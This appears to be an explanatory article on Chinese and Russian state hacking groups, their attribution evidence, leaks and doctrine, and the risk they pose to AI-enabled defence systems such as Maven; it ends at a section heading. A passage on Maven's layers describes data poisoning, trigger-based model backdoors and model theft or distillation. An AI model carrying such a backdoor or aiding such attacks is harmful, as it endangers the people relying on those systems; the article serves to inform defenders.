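# Chinese and Russian state hacking groups and AI-enabled defence systems

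## The groups, their targets and the kinds of evidence

Armed forces now use trained models to pick objects out of images, plan operations, suggest targets and steer drones. An AI-enabled defence system is the software or equipment that contains such a model, together with its data, cloud hosting and suppliers. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its annual public threat assessment that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts.

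Hacking groups tied to the Chinese and Russian states break into the companies, research institutes, cloud services and military networks that AI-enabled defence systems depend on. The US agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks. They describe Russia as a persistent and advanced threat in both cyberattacks and foreign intelligence collection. It is much less clear how often these hackers reach the AI itself rather than just the ordinary computers around it.

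### What an advanced persistent threat is

Security analysts call these groups advanced persistent threats (APTs), meaning skilled, well-resourced hackers, usually working for a state, who seek long-term hidden access to chosen targets. The standard definition is the glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* from NIST, the US standards institute. Under it, an APT can combine cyber, physical and deceptive means, pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, and adapts when defenders resist. It typically wants to steal information, impede a mission, or get into position to do either later. The definition does not mention states, so a patient and wealthy criminal gang would fit it, but in practice most people use the term for government-backed groups.

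Investigators usually start with traces of a break-in, such as a piece of malware, a server address or a habit of working at certain hours. They group break-ins with matching traces into a threat cluster, a set of intrusions that probably share one operator. Under Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), a new cluster gets the label "UNC", for uncategorised, and a number. When the evidence improves, analysts give the cluster a proper name or merge it into a group they already know. UNC2452 was once such a cluster, and Microsoft now lists it as an alias of the Russian group APT29. Attribution is the further judgement that a given group, company or state agency carried out an intrusion.

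Each large security firm does this work separately and picks its own names. CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion* compares the main schemes. CrowdStrike uses animals, with Panda for China and Bear for Russia. Microsoft switched to weather in 2023, with Typhoon and Blizzard, and Google added Castle and Relic in July 2026. One Russian group is known as APT28, Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard and Lake Relic. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the research arm of the security firm Trend Micro, calls it Pawn Storm. "GRU Unit 26165" refers to the military unit that Western governments say employs the hackers, while the other names refer to activity that analysts have grouped together.

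Translation between the naming schemes is only approximate. Microsoft and CrowdStrike began to publish a joint list of equivalents in 2025, but Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says there is no plan for a single standard. Google explains that different organisations' groups seldom match exactly because no two organisations see the same activity. For example, the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) groups APT27, UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon together as the work of two Chinese freelancers. Microsoft lists APT27 under two names, Linen Typhoon and Circle Typhoon, and treats Silk Typhoon as separate from both. A count of attacks "by APT27" drawn from several reports may therefore combine the activity of different groups.

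The table gives the main groups, with the sponsor that governments have named in public.

| Usual name | Public attribution | Weather name | Animal name | Castle or Relic name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia: GRU Unit 26165 | Forest Blizzard | Fancy Bear | Lake Relic |
| Sandworm (APT44) | Russia: GRU Unit 74455 | Seashell Blizzard | Voodoo Bear | Sandworm Relic |
| APT29 | Russia: SVR | Midnight Blizzard | Cozy Bear | Ice Relic |
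| Turla | Russia: FSB | Secret Blizzard | Venomous Bear | Turla Relic |
| Gamaredon | Russia: FSB | Aqua Blizzard | Primitive Bear | none listed |
| Volt Typhoon | China: state-sponsored, agency not specified | Volt Typhoon | Vanguard Panda | none listed |
| Salt Typhoon | China: companies serving state security and the military | Salt Typhoon | Operator Panda | none listed |
| Silk Typhoon | China: freelancers selling to the state | Silk Typhoon | Murky Panda | none listed |
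| APT27 | China: freelancers selling to the state | Linen Typhoon, Circle Typhoon | Emissary Panda | Shore Castle |
| APT31 | China: Ministry of State Security | Violet Typhoon | Judgment Panda | Tide Castle |

### The agencies behind the groups

China's main intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, buys much of its hacking. The FBI describes a market in which the ministry and the national police hire companies that also sell legitimate cybersecurity services. One of these companies, i-Soon, worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two organisations across 31 provinces and municipalities, selling them stolen data and platforms for their own hacking. Some freelancers steal data first and look for a buyer afterwards. Yin KeCheng, one of the two men the FBI connects with APT27, told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military" and hoped to buy a car with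 the proceeds. So a theft from a defence company does not always mean that somebody in Beijing ordered it.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also has hackers. On 19 April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and turned part of it into the Cyberspace Force, directly under the Central Military Commission, the top military body. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) reconstructs the new organisation from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other open records. It identifies five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, which collect intelligence for the military theatres, and a Cyberspace Operations Base for offensive work. PLA hackers used to have a reputation for crude theft and moonlighting, and Costello thinks central control probably explains much of their improvement over the past decade. His sources are good evidence that a unit exists and of where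 it sits, but much weaker evidence of which intrusions it carried out.

Contractors make the two Chinese sponsors harder to tell apart. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, names three companies that supply both the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. The activity it describes only partly overlaps with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon. Former PLA members work in QTFY, a contractor group with ties to the ministry, according to the FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

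Russia relies more on its own services. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of cyber operations by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, announced sanctions against three GRU units and 18 officers. The Record's *UK sanctions Russian cyber spies accused of facilitating murders* identifies Unit 26165 as APT28, which Britain accuses of attempted break-ins at Western logistics firms, and Unit 74455 as Sandworm, known above all for destructive attacks. Unit 29155 allegedly used WhisperGate, malware that destroyed data in Ukraine just before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Western governments attribute APT29 to the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, and Turla and Gamaredon to the FSB, which is mainly a domestic security service but also spies abroad.

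These groups do not always work alone. TrendAI tracks a smaller Russia-aligned cluster that has reportedly handed its access to Sandworm. If so, the people who broke in were not the people who did the damage.

### The layers of a system such as Maven

Maven is an example of an AI-enabled defence system that hackers could attack. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with computer vision. The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone footage and other feeds on one map. Trained models mark objects that may be military targets, and officers decide what to do about them. Maven is therefore also a command-and-control system, which is software that commanders use to see the battlefield and give orders.

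At the sensor and data layer, an intruder who can read the feeds learns what the other side can and cannot see. An intruder who can alter them may get the model to misread a scene. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion piece by the US Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants, notes that an attacker can fool a model with prepared inputs without breaking in, but needs some idea of how the model decides and a way to influence what it receives.

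Training takes place earlier and often somewhere else, for instance at a contractor whose staff label images. An intruder with access to that work could try data poisoning, planting altered examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The model could then pass its ordinary tests but contain a model backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain marking on a vehicle.

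The finished model is also worth stealing, because anyone with a copy can take their time searching it for blind spots. An outsider who can ask a model enough questions may not need a copy, since the answers can be used to train an imitation. Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, reports that US agencies named six China-based companies in a warning about this kind of copying. The campaigns targeted leading US AI models, not military systems.

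The cloud host stores the data and runs the model. Its identity system checks who a user is and issues the tokens that give access to accounts, so an intruder with a stolen or forged token can see everything a legitimate user can without attacking the AI. Some armed forces reduce the risk by running their cloud disconnected from the internet. Google's *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026) lists NATO and the German and British militaries among the customers for Google's disconnected cloud. Isolation blocks the easiest routes in, but updates still have to be brought in from outside, and staff and contractors still need access.

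The user's device is a less valuable target but often an easier one. An officer's laptop or tablet displays the same map and may hold the passwords for the rest of the system. Suppliers are involved in every layer. The defence industrial base consists of the contractors, subcontractors and research bodies that design, make and maintain military equipment and software. Google finds that China-linked groups are the most active espionage threat to this base by volume. It has also seen attempts to compromise defence companies, perhaps as a way into the military units they work with.

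There is plenty of public evidence that these groups target suppliers, cloud accounts and devices, but little that they target training data or models. Pleasants bases his case on academic experiments and an analogy with Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid. He considers it plausible that Chinese researchers are preparing attacks on training data or models, but gives no example of a state that has poisoned a military model.

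### Four aims

Espionage means learning what an opponent knows, has and intends, and its targets can be unexpected. TrendAI found APT28 targeting a national weather service as well as a defence ministry and a parliament, and notes that militaries use weather data to plan drone flights and artillery fire.

Hackers who steal designs have a different aim, although the break-in may look identical. They want source code, drawings or test results that let a rival manufacturer copy a product or let engineers work out how to defeat it. A stolen design can stay useful for as long as the equipment is in service, whereas information about a unit's position is out of date within hours.

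Some intruders take little and remain in the systems they enter because they want access for later use. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*, the Pentagon cites Volt Typhoon's penetration of US critical infrastructure as a sign that China could disrupt American military operations in a conflict. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to US transport. That forecast rests partly on inferring the intentions of intruders who have so far done nothing visible with their access.

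Sabotage leaves less room for argument. In October 2022 Sandworm tripped circuit breakers in Ukrainian substations while Russian missiles were striking Ukrainian cities.

Defenders often cannot tell which of the four aims an intruder has until the damage occurs, because the same hidden access would serve any of them. The target is usually the best clue. A silent intruder in a water utility's network is probably waiting to act later, since the utility has few secrets to steal. An intruder in a missile manufacturer's network could be stealing secrets, waiting or both.

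### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions take a similar course. The hackers first look for a way in by scanning the internet for machines with known flaws or studying who works at the target. They usually send their traffic through a relay network, a chain of hijacked or rented devices that hides where it comes from. In the victim's logs, the traffic may then appear to come from an ordinary home router in the same country.

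Hackers often begin an intrusion by sending the target a message. TrendAI reports that one China-aligned cluster corresponded with its targets for weeks under corporate identities before sending them malware. Hackers also get in through edge devices, which are routers, firewalls, VPN gateways and similar appliances between an organisation's network and the internet. Google sees groups such as UNC5221 using this route more often. Hackers can also reach a target through a supplier, service provider or software component that it trusts, which is called a supply-chain compromise.

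Hackers' most prized way into a system is a zero-day, a flaw they exploit before the software's maker has a fix. APT28 had one for Microsoft Office in early 2026, and set up its servers about two weeks before the flaw became public. Flaws that already have a fix can be nearly as useful. Gamaredon kept exploiting a flaw in the archive program WinRAR for months after it was fixed, because WinRAR does not update itself and many users never installed the new version.

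Once inside, the intruders make sure they can get back in after a restart or a password change. They collect more passwords and tokens, gain administrator rights, and move from machine to machine towards the data or controls they want. Their malware needs instructions throughout, which traditionally came from a control server that defenders could find and block. Many groups now hide the instructions in common office services. One China-aligned group leaves them in unsent email drafts in Microsoft 365, so it never sends a suspicious message. Turla routes outside communication for all the infected machines on a network through just one of them, which leaves much less traffic to notice. TrendAI advises defenders to watch what programs and accounts do, not only which addresses they connect to.

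In the last stage, the hackers copy data out, wait, or cause damage. Dwell time is the time between the break-in and its discovery. A long dwell time lets the intruder steal more and can leave investigators with less evidence, because the organisation may have deleted the logs from the first weeks before anyone looks for them.

### The kinds of evidence

Governments can draw on intercepted messages and informants, but they publish only a small part of what they have. They choose what to publish partly to serve policy and partly to inform the public. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) praised the US agencies' analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that they hedged on specific operations still under way.

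Court records are more concrete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* names individuals and links to the indictments, and its *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* ties APT31 to the Ministry of State Security. An indictment is still only an accusation, and it is not tested at trial if the defendants stay in China or Russia. Leaked files are useful because they were not written for outsiders, but the leaker chose what to release, and a contractor's papers may include boasts to customers.

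Reports on investigated intrusions come mostly from security firms, which examine the victims' machines and can describe a break-in step by step. These firms see their own customers best, and they sell protection against the attacks they report. *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* includes a few pages of findings on defence suppliers in a document that promotes Google's cloud to governments, and in it Google calls its own analysis "unbiased". The findings may well be right, but a ranking by volume can count only detected intrusions, so it will tend to understate the stealthiest groups. Attribution from malware alone is also getting harder because, as TrendAI notes, many groups now rent or share their tools.

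Wartime observation, chiefly from Ukraine, concerns software that soldiers are using at the time. But both armies have reasons to hide their losses and inflate their successes, and outsiders can seldom inspect the equipment. AI providers' logs record precisely what a hacker asked a model to do, but often don't show what then happened on the victim's network. A provider sees only its own service, so it misses hackers who run an openly available model on their own computers. It also has a reputation to protect when it decides which cases to publish.

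Laboratory experiments can prove that an attack on a model works under stated conditions, but researchers often start with access that a real intruder would first have to gain, and a striking success is easier to publish than a failure. Audits, such as the US Army's audit of its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform, examine real systems and find weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. Their results quickly go out of date, since developers may fix a flaw soon after it is reported, and for military software the public sees only what an agency releases or somebody leaks.

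## Official accusations, court records and leaked files

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized three internet domains that it linked to Chinese state hackers. The same day, the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military unit that operates against foreign hackers, issued an advisory about the group behind the domains, which calls itself QTFY. This case has more public evidence than most, including an FBI agent's sworn affidavit, long lists of servers, and separate measurements by a telecoms company. Many news reports still got the case partly wrong by treating organisations that QTFY had attacked as ones it had broken into.

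### A small company in Nanjing

The FBI, NSA and CNMF attribute QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. A CNN report on CTV News found that the company's business records for 2025 list only 17 employees, and that it recently advertised for engineers capable of "large-scale penetration projects". According to the affidavit, former PLA members on the staff use their old contacts to win contracts for offensive hacking. The Justice Department says the company's customers include the PLA and the Ministry of State Security, and CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* adds that the ministry paid the company. A payment is stronger evidence of a link than personal contacts, but it does not show which break-in, if any, the money was for. The FBI told reporters that QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government but did not name them,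 according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*.

The agencies also list the company's business partners as of June 2026. Two are ministry units that have dealt with other hacking contractors. Unit 0718 had a relationship with a company associated with Salt Typhoon, and Unit 9086, in the southern region of Guangxi, had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Another partner is a branch of the national centre for testing IT security. As of September 2021, that centre was giving the ministry's 13th Bureau software flaws to review before publication, so the bureau had early access to potential zero-days.

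Some of QTFY's private partners work on technology for China's military. Nanjing Lexbell won a bid in June 2025 to build a data-mining tool that supports the design of command-and-control systems. Fujian Ares was a finalist or winner for at least six radio-frequency projects at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The agencies do not claim that QTFY stole anything for these projects, and the firms may know each other only because the industry is small.

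### The scanner and the relay network

QTFY uses a platform called QScan to look for ways into computer systems. One server hands out tasks, a pool of rented machines, mostly outside China, carries them out, and a second server collects the results. The system held over 200 exploits, or pieces of code that take advantage of a known flaw. On one day in 2024 it processed more than two million tasks. Many of these only copied web pages or recorded which certificates a site used, so there were fewer attacks than tasks.

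QTFY's archive of nearly a decade of scan results may be more useful than the daily scanning. When somebody finds a flaw in a particular VPN gateway, the hackers can look up who owns one instead of searching the internet again, which leaves the owners little time to install the fix.

QTFY's relay network is called QTRouter. Users connect through a specially prepared router, and their traffic then passes through a chain of hijacked household devices, cloud servers and commercial proxy services. Lumen, a US telecoms company that tracked the system for a year, found that QTFY had bought corporate subscriptions to Fastlink, one of the services people in China use to get around state censorship. The hackers' traffic therefore came out of the same machines as that of thousands of customers watching videos, and the addresses changed constantly, so blocking a list of them would have achieved little.

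The government agencies are more confident than Lumen about who ran the network. Lumen saw people managing it from internet addresses assigned to Nanjing. It concludes that the operation "may originate" there but warns that such an address cannot establish where a person is. The agencies concluded that both QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel used QTRouter. They based this on unusual versions of the short line of text that a program sends to identify itself to a server, which came from Chinese addresses. They place these users in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan but do not explain how they know that some of them worked for the government. Lumen's report supports the official case but is not entirely independent of it, because Lumen had shared its findings with US agencies.

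QTFY itself left better clues in an email account called "qtfy100", which received complaints about attacks in November 2019 and August 2020. One victim, a healthcare organisation, wrote that "attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong". Companies that rent out servers commonly forward such complaints to the customer, which would tie the account to the attacks.

Lumen calls the operation a "quartermaster", a supplier that equips other hackers and does not carry out intrusions itself, whereas the agencies describe a hacking group with victims of its own. Both could be right, since a company can use the tools it sells. If QTFY does supply other hackers, anyone who finds a QTRouter address in their logs would know that the intruder used QTFY's service, but not which customer it was. Dakota Cary, a China analyst at the security firm SentinelOne, told CNN that such companies "make it harder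 for defenders to cluster activity".

### Targets and victims

The Justice Department's announcement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), named NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several departments as "among the targets". The FBI agent's affidavit was more exact. According to CNN, it listed three Energy Department national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and another health agency among the "victims", but described the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate only as "targeted".

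News reports soon dropped the distinction. The Reuters story that KSL ran as *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* opened with break-ins at all four, then gave the affidavit's different list of victims in the next paragraph. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reported that the hackers had "gained access" to the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA. Two days after the announcement, TechRadar made the same claim in its headline, *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*.

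According to the agencies' own timeline, QTFY scanned the Senate in March 2026 but failed to get in, which contradicts these reports. The table compares some of the entries.

| Organisation | What QTFY did | Outcome in the US documents |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Scanned it for flaws, March 2026 | Attempt failed |
| Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA | Used an exploit for a VPN flaw, August 2019 | Not stated; the affidavit has "targeted" |
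| Three Energy Department laboratories, National Institutes of Health | Used zero-days in an Ivanti appliance, September 2024 | The affidavit has "victims" |
| Energy sector in Taiwan | Installed remote-access malware, 2021 | Break-in |
| More than 300 organisations, including US defence contractors | Exploited a flaw in Check Point gateways, May 2024 | Data stolen |

The full timeline has 23 entries, which the agencies describe as a sample. In eight, the hackers scanned a network but failed to get in. Only the entries on the Taiwanese case and the May 2024 theft clearly describe installed malware or stolen data. In most of the others, the agencies write that QTFY "used" an exploit, often against a named kind of organisation, but don't say whether it worked. An exploit can fail because the target has already fixed the flaw, so these entries show that QTFY attacked but not that it got in.

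The May 2024 theft matters most for defence. QTFY took data from over 300 organisations in the United States and elsewhere, including American defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. The agencies don't name the contractors or describe the data. The Check Point flaw let outsiders read files on the gateway, so in some cases the stolen data may have been settings and scrambled passwords rather than designs. Those would still help with a second break-in. The advisory doesn't connect the theft with a military AI system.

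There is much less evidence about military networks, although the advisory's title includes the word "military". Lumen saw QScan continuously scan several US military networks, but it often collected very little information because of strict filtering there. It also focused less on them than on civilian sectors such as healthcare and energy.

The advisory also contains ordinary mistakes. The agencies give three different Chinese organisations the same Chinese name and record one server as first seen in July 2027, almost a year after they published the advisory. These mistakes do not undermine the main accusation, but they are a good reason to follow the agencies' own advice to check an address before blocking it.

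A judge has reviewed part of the case, but not at a trial. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Justice Department relied on "probable cause" to believe that the hackers had used the domains. A judge can find probable cause after hearing only from the government, and the standard is far lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction.

### GRU Unit 26165 and the supply routes to Ukraine

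The main accusation against Russia is broader and comes from more governments. In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries signed the NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025). They accuse Unit 26165, the GRU unit known as APT28, of spying since 2022 on companies that organise, transport and deliver aid to Ukraine. The campaign targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, including defence companies, ports, airports, air traffic managers and IT service providers.

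The hackers guessed passwords, exploited known flaws and sent emails that led to fake login pages. They usually wrote in the recipient's language and addressed each message to one person. Once they had an account, they looked for the people who coordinated transport and for companies that worked with the victim. They then used those business ties to target the partners, so a small haulier or IT firm could be attacked because of its clients.

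The hackers kept access to a victim's email by changing mailbox permissions and registering stolen accounts for multi-factor authentication, the extra login check meant to stop intruders. They collected new messages at long intervals, through ordinary email functions and from internet addresses near the victim, which made their activity hard to distinguish from an employee's.

Investigators can say much more precisely what these hackers were after than they can in the QTFY case. The accounts showed the sender and recipient of aid shipments, the train, ship or aircraft number, the route, the container numbers and the contents. An army could use that information to work out what weapons were arriving and where to strike them. The agencies do not connect any missile strike with a stolen shipping list.

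The agencies also write that the unit "likely" used cameras at border crossings, military installations and railway stations to track the shipments. In a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit tried to access, 81 per cent of the attempts were against cameras in Ukraine, 9.9 per cent in Romania and 4 per cent in Poland. The agencies do not publish a success rate. The hackers also studied a company that makes control equipment for railways, but nobody confirmed a break-in.

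Investigations of victims' networks produced technical findings about what the intruders did, but the agencies give only general reasons for believing that the intruders belonged to Unit 26165. Part of the public case for that link dates from July 2018, when US prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party and identified members of Unit 26165 by name and job. Investigators can compare a new intrusion with the methods and servers from such earlier cases, but outsiders cannot repeat the whole comparison.

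France words its accusation slightly differently. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes APT28 as an attack "methodology" (a set of tools and habits) that France has attributed to Russia. This wording separates what technicians can observe from the political decision to blame a government.

### Salt Typhoon's companies and the people charged

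In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked the companies Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie to intrusions that partly overlap with Salt Typhoon's. The hackers had been breaking into telecoms, transport, hotel and military networks since at least 2021, and also reached a US state's National Guard network. The agencies explain in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) that phone and hotel data together let Chinese intelligence track a person's movements and communications around the world.

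The hackers exploited known flaws in routers and other edge devices, and investigators found no use of zero-days. They sometimes broke into devices at organisations of no interest to them, then used trusted connections between networks to reach the real target. The agencies say they often don't know how the hackers first got in, and call this a "critical information gap".

It is also unclear what the three companies did. The agencies write that the operations "have been linked" to them, which could mean anything from carrying out the intrusions to renting servers. *Inside Salt Typhoon*, by the internet intelligence company DomainTools, assesses that at least Sichuan Juxinhe and Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong are fronts or semi-integrated subsidiaries of the Ministry of State Security. It describes the connection with the PLA as less direct and infers it partly from the choice of targets, because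 the PLA would also want access to routers in a war. That argument is weak, since a civilian spy agency has plenty of reasons to want the same routers.

Earlier relay networks also had companies behind them. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a 2024 US operation that disrupted a relay network of more than 200,000 devices. The US government attributed that network to a Chinese technology company and linked it to the group Flax Typhoon. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's network as the third of this kind that the United States has disrupted since December 2023. He expects China to rebuild, and notes that a sister network of the first has more than doubled in size since then.

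In March 2025 US prosecutors also charged eight employees of i-Soon, two Chinese police officers and two members of APT27. They accuse the employees and officers of hacking religious organisations, journalists and government agencies. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon billed the ministry and the police between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The FBI argues that contractors give the Chinese government "a layer of plausible deniability". Charging officials and contractors in the same scheme is meant to remove some of that deniability. All 12 were still at large when the US Department of Justice announced the charges.

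The earlier indictment of seven alleged members of APT31 is more directly relevant to the defence industry. Most of the publicity concerned politicians and critics of China, but prosecutors also said the group had hacked a company that makes flight simulators for the US military. This is evidence that the group was interested in military technology, though the alleged hacking predates the current generation of military AI.

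Annual threat assessments add little proof to these cases. The 2026 American assessment and the 2025 annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both name China and Russia. The British review describes China as highly sophisticated and Russia as capable and irresponsible. The advisories on QTFY, Unit 26165 and Salt Typhoon are more useful because they list traces that network defenders can search for in their own logs.

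### What the contractors' own papers show

In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of files from the hacking contractor i-Soon on the code-sharing website GitHub, including contracts, sales brochures and office chat. The files showed that its clients were Chinese police, intelligence and military organisations, and that its victims included Tibetan exile groups and hospitals in Taiwan. Employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is a good sign that the files were real.

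The strongest evidence in the leaked i-Soon files concerns the company's customers and finances. Staff complained about low pay and pursued contracts with local police bureaus. The brochures, which advertise tools for taking over social media accounts and spying on phones, are weaker evidence because they do not show that the tools worked or that anyone used them. The US charges a year later support the general picture, but prosecutors may have drawn on the leak, so the two sources are not fully independent.

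The best comparable leak from Russia concerns NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company. An anonymous source angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave the company's papers to a German journalist, and a group of newspapers published their findings in March 2023. Most of the papers date from 2016 to 2021. Vulkan worked on a system called Scan, which, much like QScan, would search the internet for vulnerable machines and store the results for later attacks. One document links Scan to the GRU's Unit 74455, known as Sandworm. Another project, Amezit, included tools for controlling the internet in a region and spreading disinformation there. A third provided a training environment for attacks on railways, airports and utilities.

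The Vulkan papers reveal more about intent than i-Soon's do, because a customer that orders a course on attacking railways presumably wants people who can attack them. Western intelligence agencies and outside experts judged the documents authentic. But Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that studied them for the newspapers, could not tell whether Vulkan had finished the tools or whether the GRU had used them.

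In November 2025 a Chinese security blog reported a leak from Knownsec, a large Beijing security company best known for ZoomEye, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The blog described more than 12,000 files, including spyware for all the common operating systems, a list of 80 foreign targets, and records of stolen data. The data supposedly included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records and three terabytes of South Korean call logs. GitHub soon removed the files. Few outsiders have seen the complete set, so the total and some of the more dramatic claims are less certain than the contents of the i-Soon leak. A spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry said she was unaware of any breach at Knownsec.

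The leaks are strong evidence that both states buy hacking tools from private companies. The widely reported documents describe scanners, spyware, stolen databases and attacks on infrastructure, but no order to steal or tamper with a military AI model. However, many of the leaked documents are several years old, and they come from only three companies.

### Doctrine on attacking an enemy's decisions

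For decades, Chinese and Russian military writers have discussed attacks on an opponent's decision-making. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed PLA textbooks and other Chinese military writing. These texts describe war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders, weapons and communications, which an army can win by making the enemy's system collapse, without destroying most of the enemy's forces.

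Engstrom describes four ways to do this. The attacker can cut the flow of information, for example by attacking data links. It can hit essential functions such as command, reconnaissance and firepower, or break the physical connections between the parts. It can also slow the cycle in which the enemy finds a target, decides, attacks and checks the result. An AI-enabled defence system such as Maven is meant to speed up that cycle, so under this theory it would be an obvious target.

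The PLA now expects to use AI for such attacks as well. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in the American system quickly, then combine different forces to strike them. QScan's archive would suit the first step, since it holds years of information about weak points in American networks, but there is no public evidence that the PLA uses it that way.

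Russian theory focuses more on what the opponent believes. In 2011 the Russian defence ministry published a paper on its activities in the "information space". Its definition of information war includes damaging an opponent's information systems and forcing a state to take decisions that benefit its enemy. In reflexive control, an older Soviet idea, one side deceives the other with information that leads it to choose, apparently freely, the course the first side wants. Someone who applied this to a military AI might leave it running but alter its input data, so that officers trusted false information.

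The main reason to take these texts seriously is that they explain why a state would pay for quiet, long-term access to military networks. But they are general and often academic. Military textbooks describe what an author thinks an army should be able to do, and some of it never happens. The motive in the texts fits many observed intrusions, but it cannot help to identify the intruder because most large armies share it. American doctrine, for example, also treats the enemy's command networks as targets.

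### Denials and counter-accusations

China rejected the QTFY accusation the next day. The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). In July he had given almost the same answer to a different accusation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. repeatedly using "cyber security" as excuse* (2026). He did not discuss the specific evidence in either reported reply. After the QTFY announcement, for instance, he did not dispute the payments from the ministry or explain what the Nanjing company does.

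His complaint about evidence refers to a real standard. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should substantiate such accusations. They did not agree on how much proof is enough, and no international court or agency regularly checks the evidence, so each government decides for itself what to publish.

China accuses the United States of the same conduct. The best-developed case concerns the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had "solid evidence" of an NSA intrusion there. It alleged that the NSA had first broken into employees' phones in 2022 through a flaw in a messaging service, then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and later deployed 42 hacking tools. China's national computer emergency centre published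 a technical report on the case. Lin concludes that the choice of target would be consistent with preparing for sabotage, because networks, power grids and financial systems depend on accurate time. Lin is inferring intent from access, as the United States does with Volt Typhoon.

A second case concerns the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. In the state-run Global Times article *China rejects US cyber smear*, Feng (2026) writes that the Games' information systems faced more than 270,000 attacks from abroad. The Chinese security company 360 says it found clues pointing to the NSA's hacking unit and to individual staff. Chinese police put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list. The attack total is not very informative, because automated scanners constantly probe every large public network, and QScan alone ran far more tasks than that in a day.

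Feng also quotes an unnamed expert on NightEagle, a group whose attacks China has monitored since 2023. The group allegedly steals information from Chinese semiconductor, quantum, AI and defence organisations, with a special interest in AI for the aerospace sector. If this is true, Chinese defence research is a target of the same kind of theft that Western governments accuse China of committing. The public attribution is weak. When the Chinese security company QiAnXin first described the group in 2025, it placed the hackers in North America largely because they worked from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time. Working hours can suggest a time zone, but they do not identify an employer, and hackers can choose them to mislead.

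Lin says that the United States has never responded to the time centre case. The US embassy did comment to reporters in October 2025, but it repeated that China was the most active cyber threat to American networks instead of addressing the allegation. The accusation is plausible, because documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency hacks Chinese targets, but outsiders still have only China's account of this case.

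Russia also denies state hacking, though sometimes without ruling out that Russians were responsible. In June 2017 Vladimir Putin told journalists that hackers were like artists and that patriotic ones might act on their own against people who spoke badly of Russia, but that the Russian state did not do such things. Independent hackers might explain an attack on a political party, but that explanation fits much less well with Unit 26165's campaign, in which the hackers spent more than two years collecting train numbers and cargo lists that would mainly be useful to an army.

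## Intrusions at defence suppliers and research institutes

Security firms that examine victims' computers publish far more than governments do about how break-ins worked, but they can seldom tell who ordered them. One of the most detailed accounts describes a break-in at a medical research institution in North America, where hackers searched staff email for information about AI, drones and military operations in the Indo-Pacific.

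### UNC6508 and the "Patroit" rule

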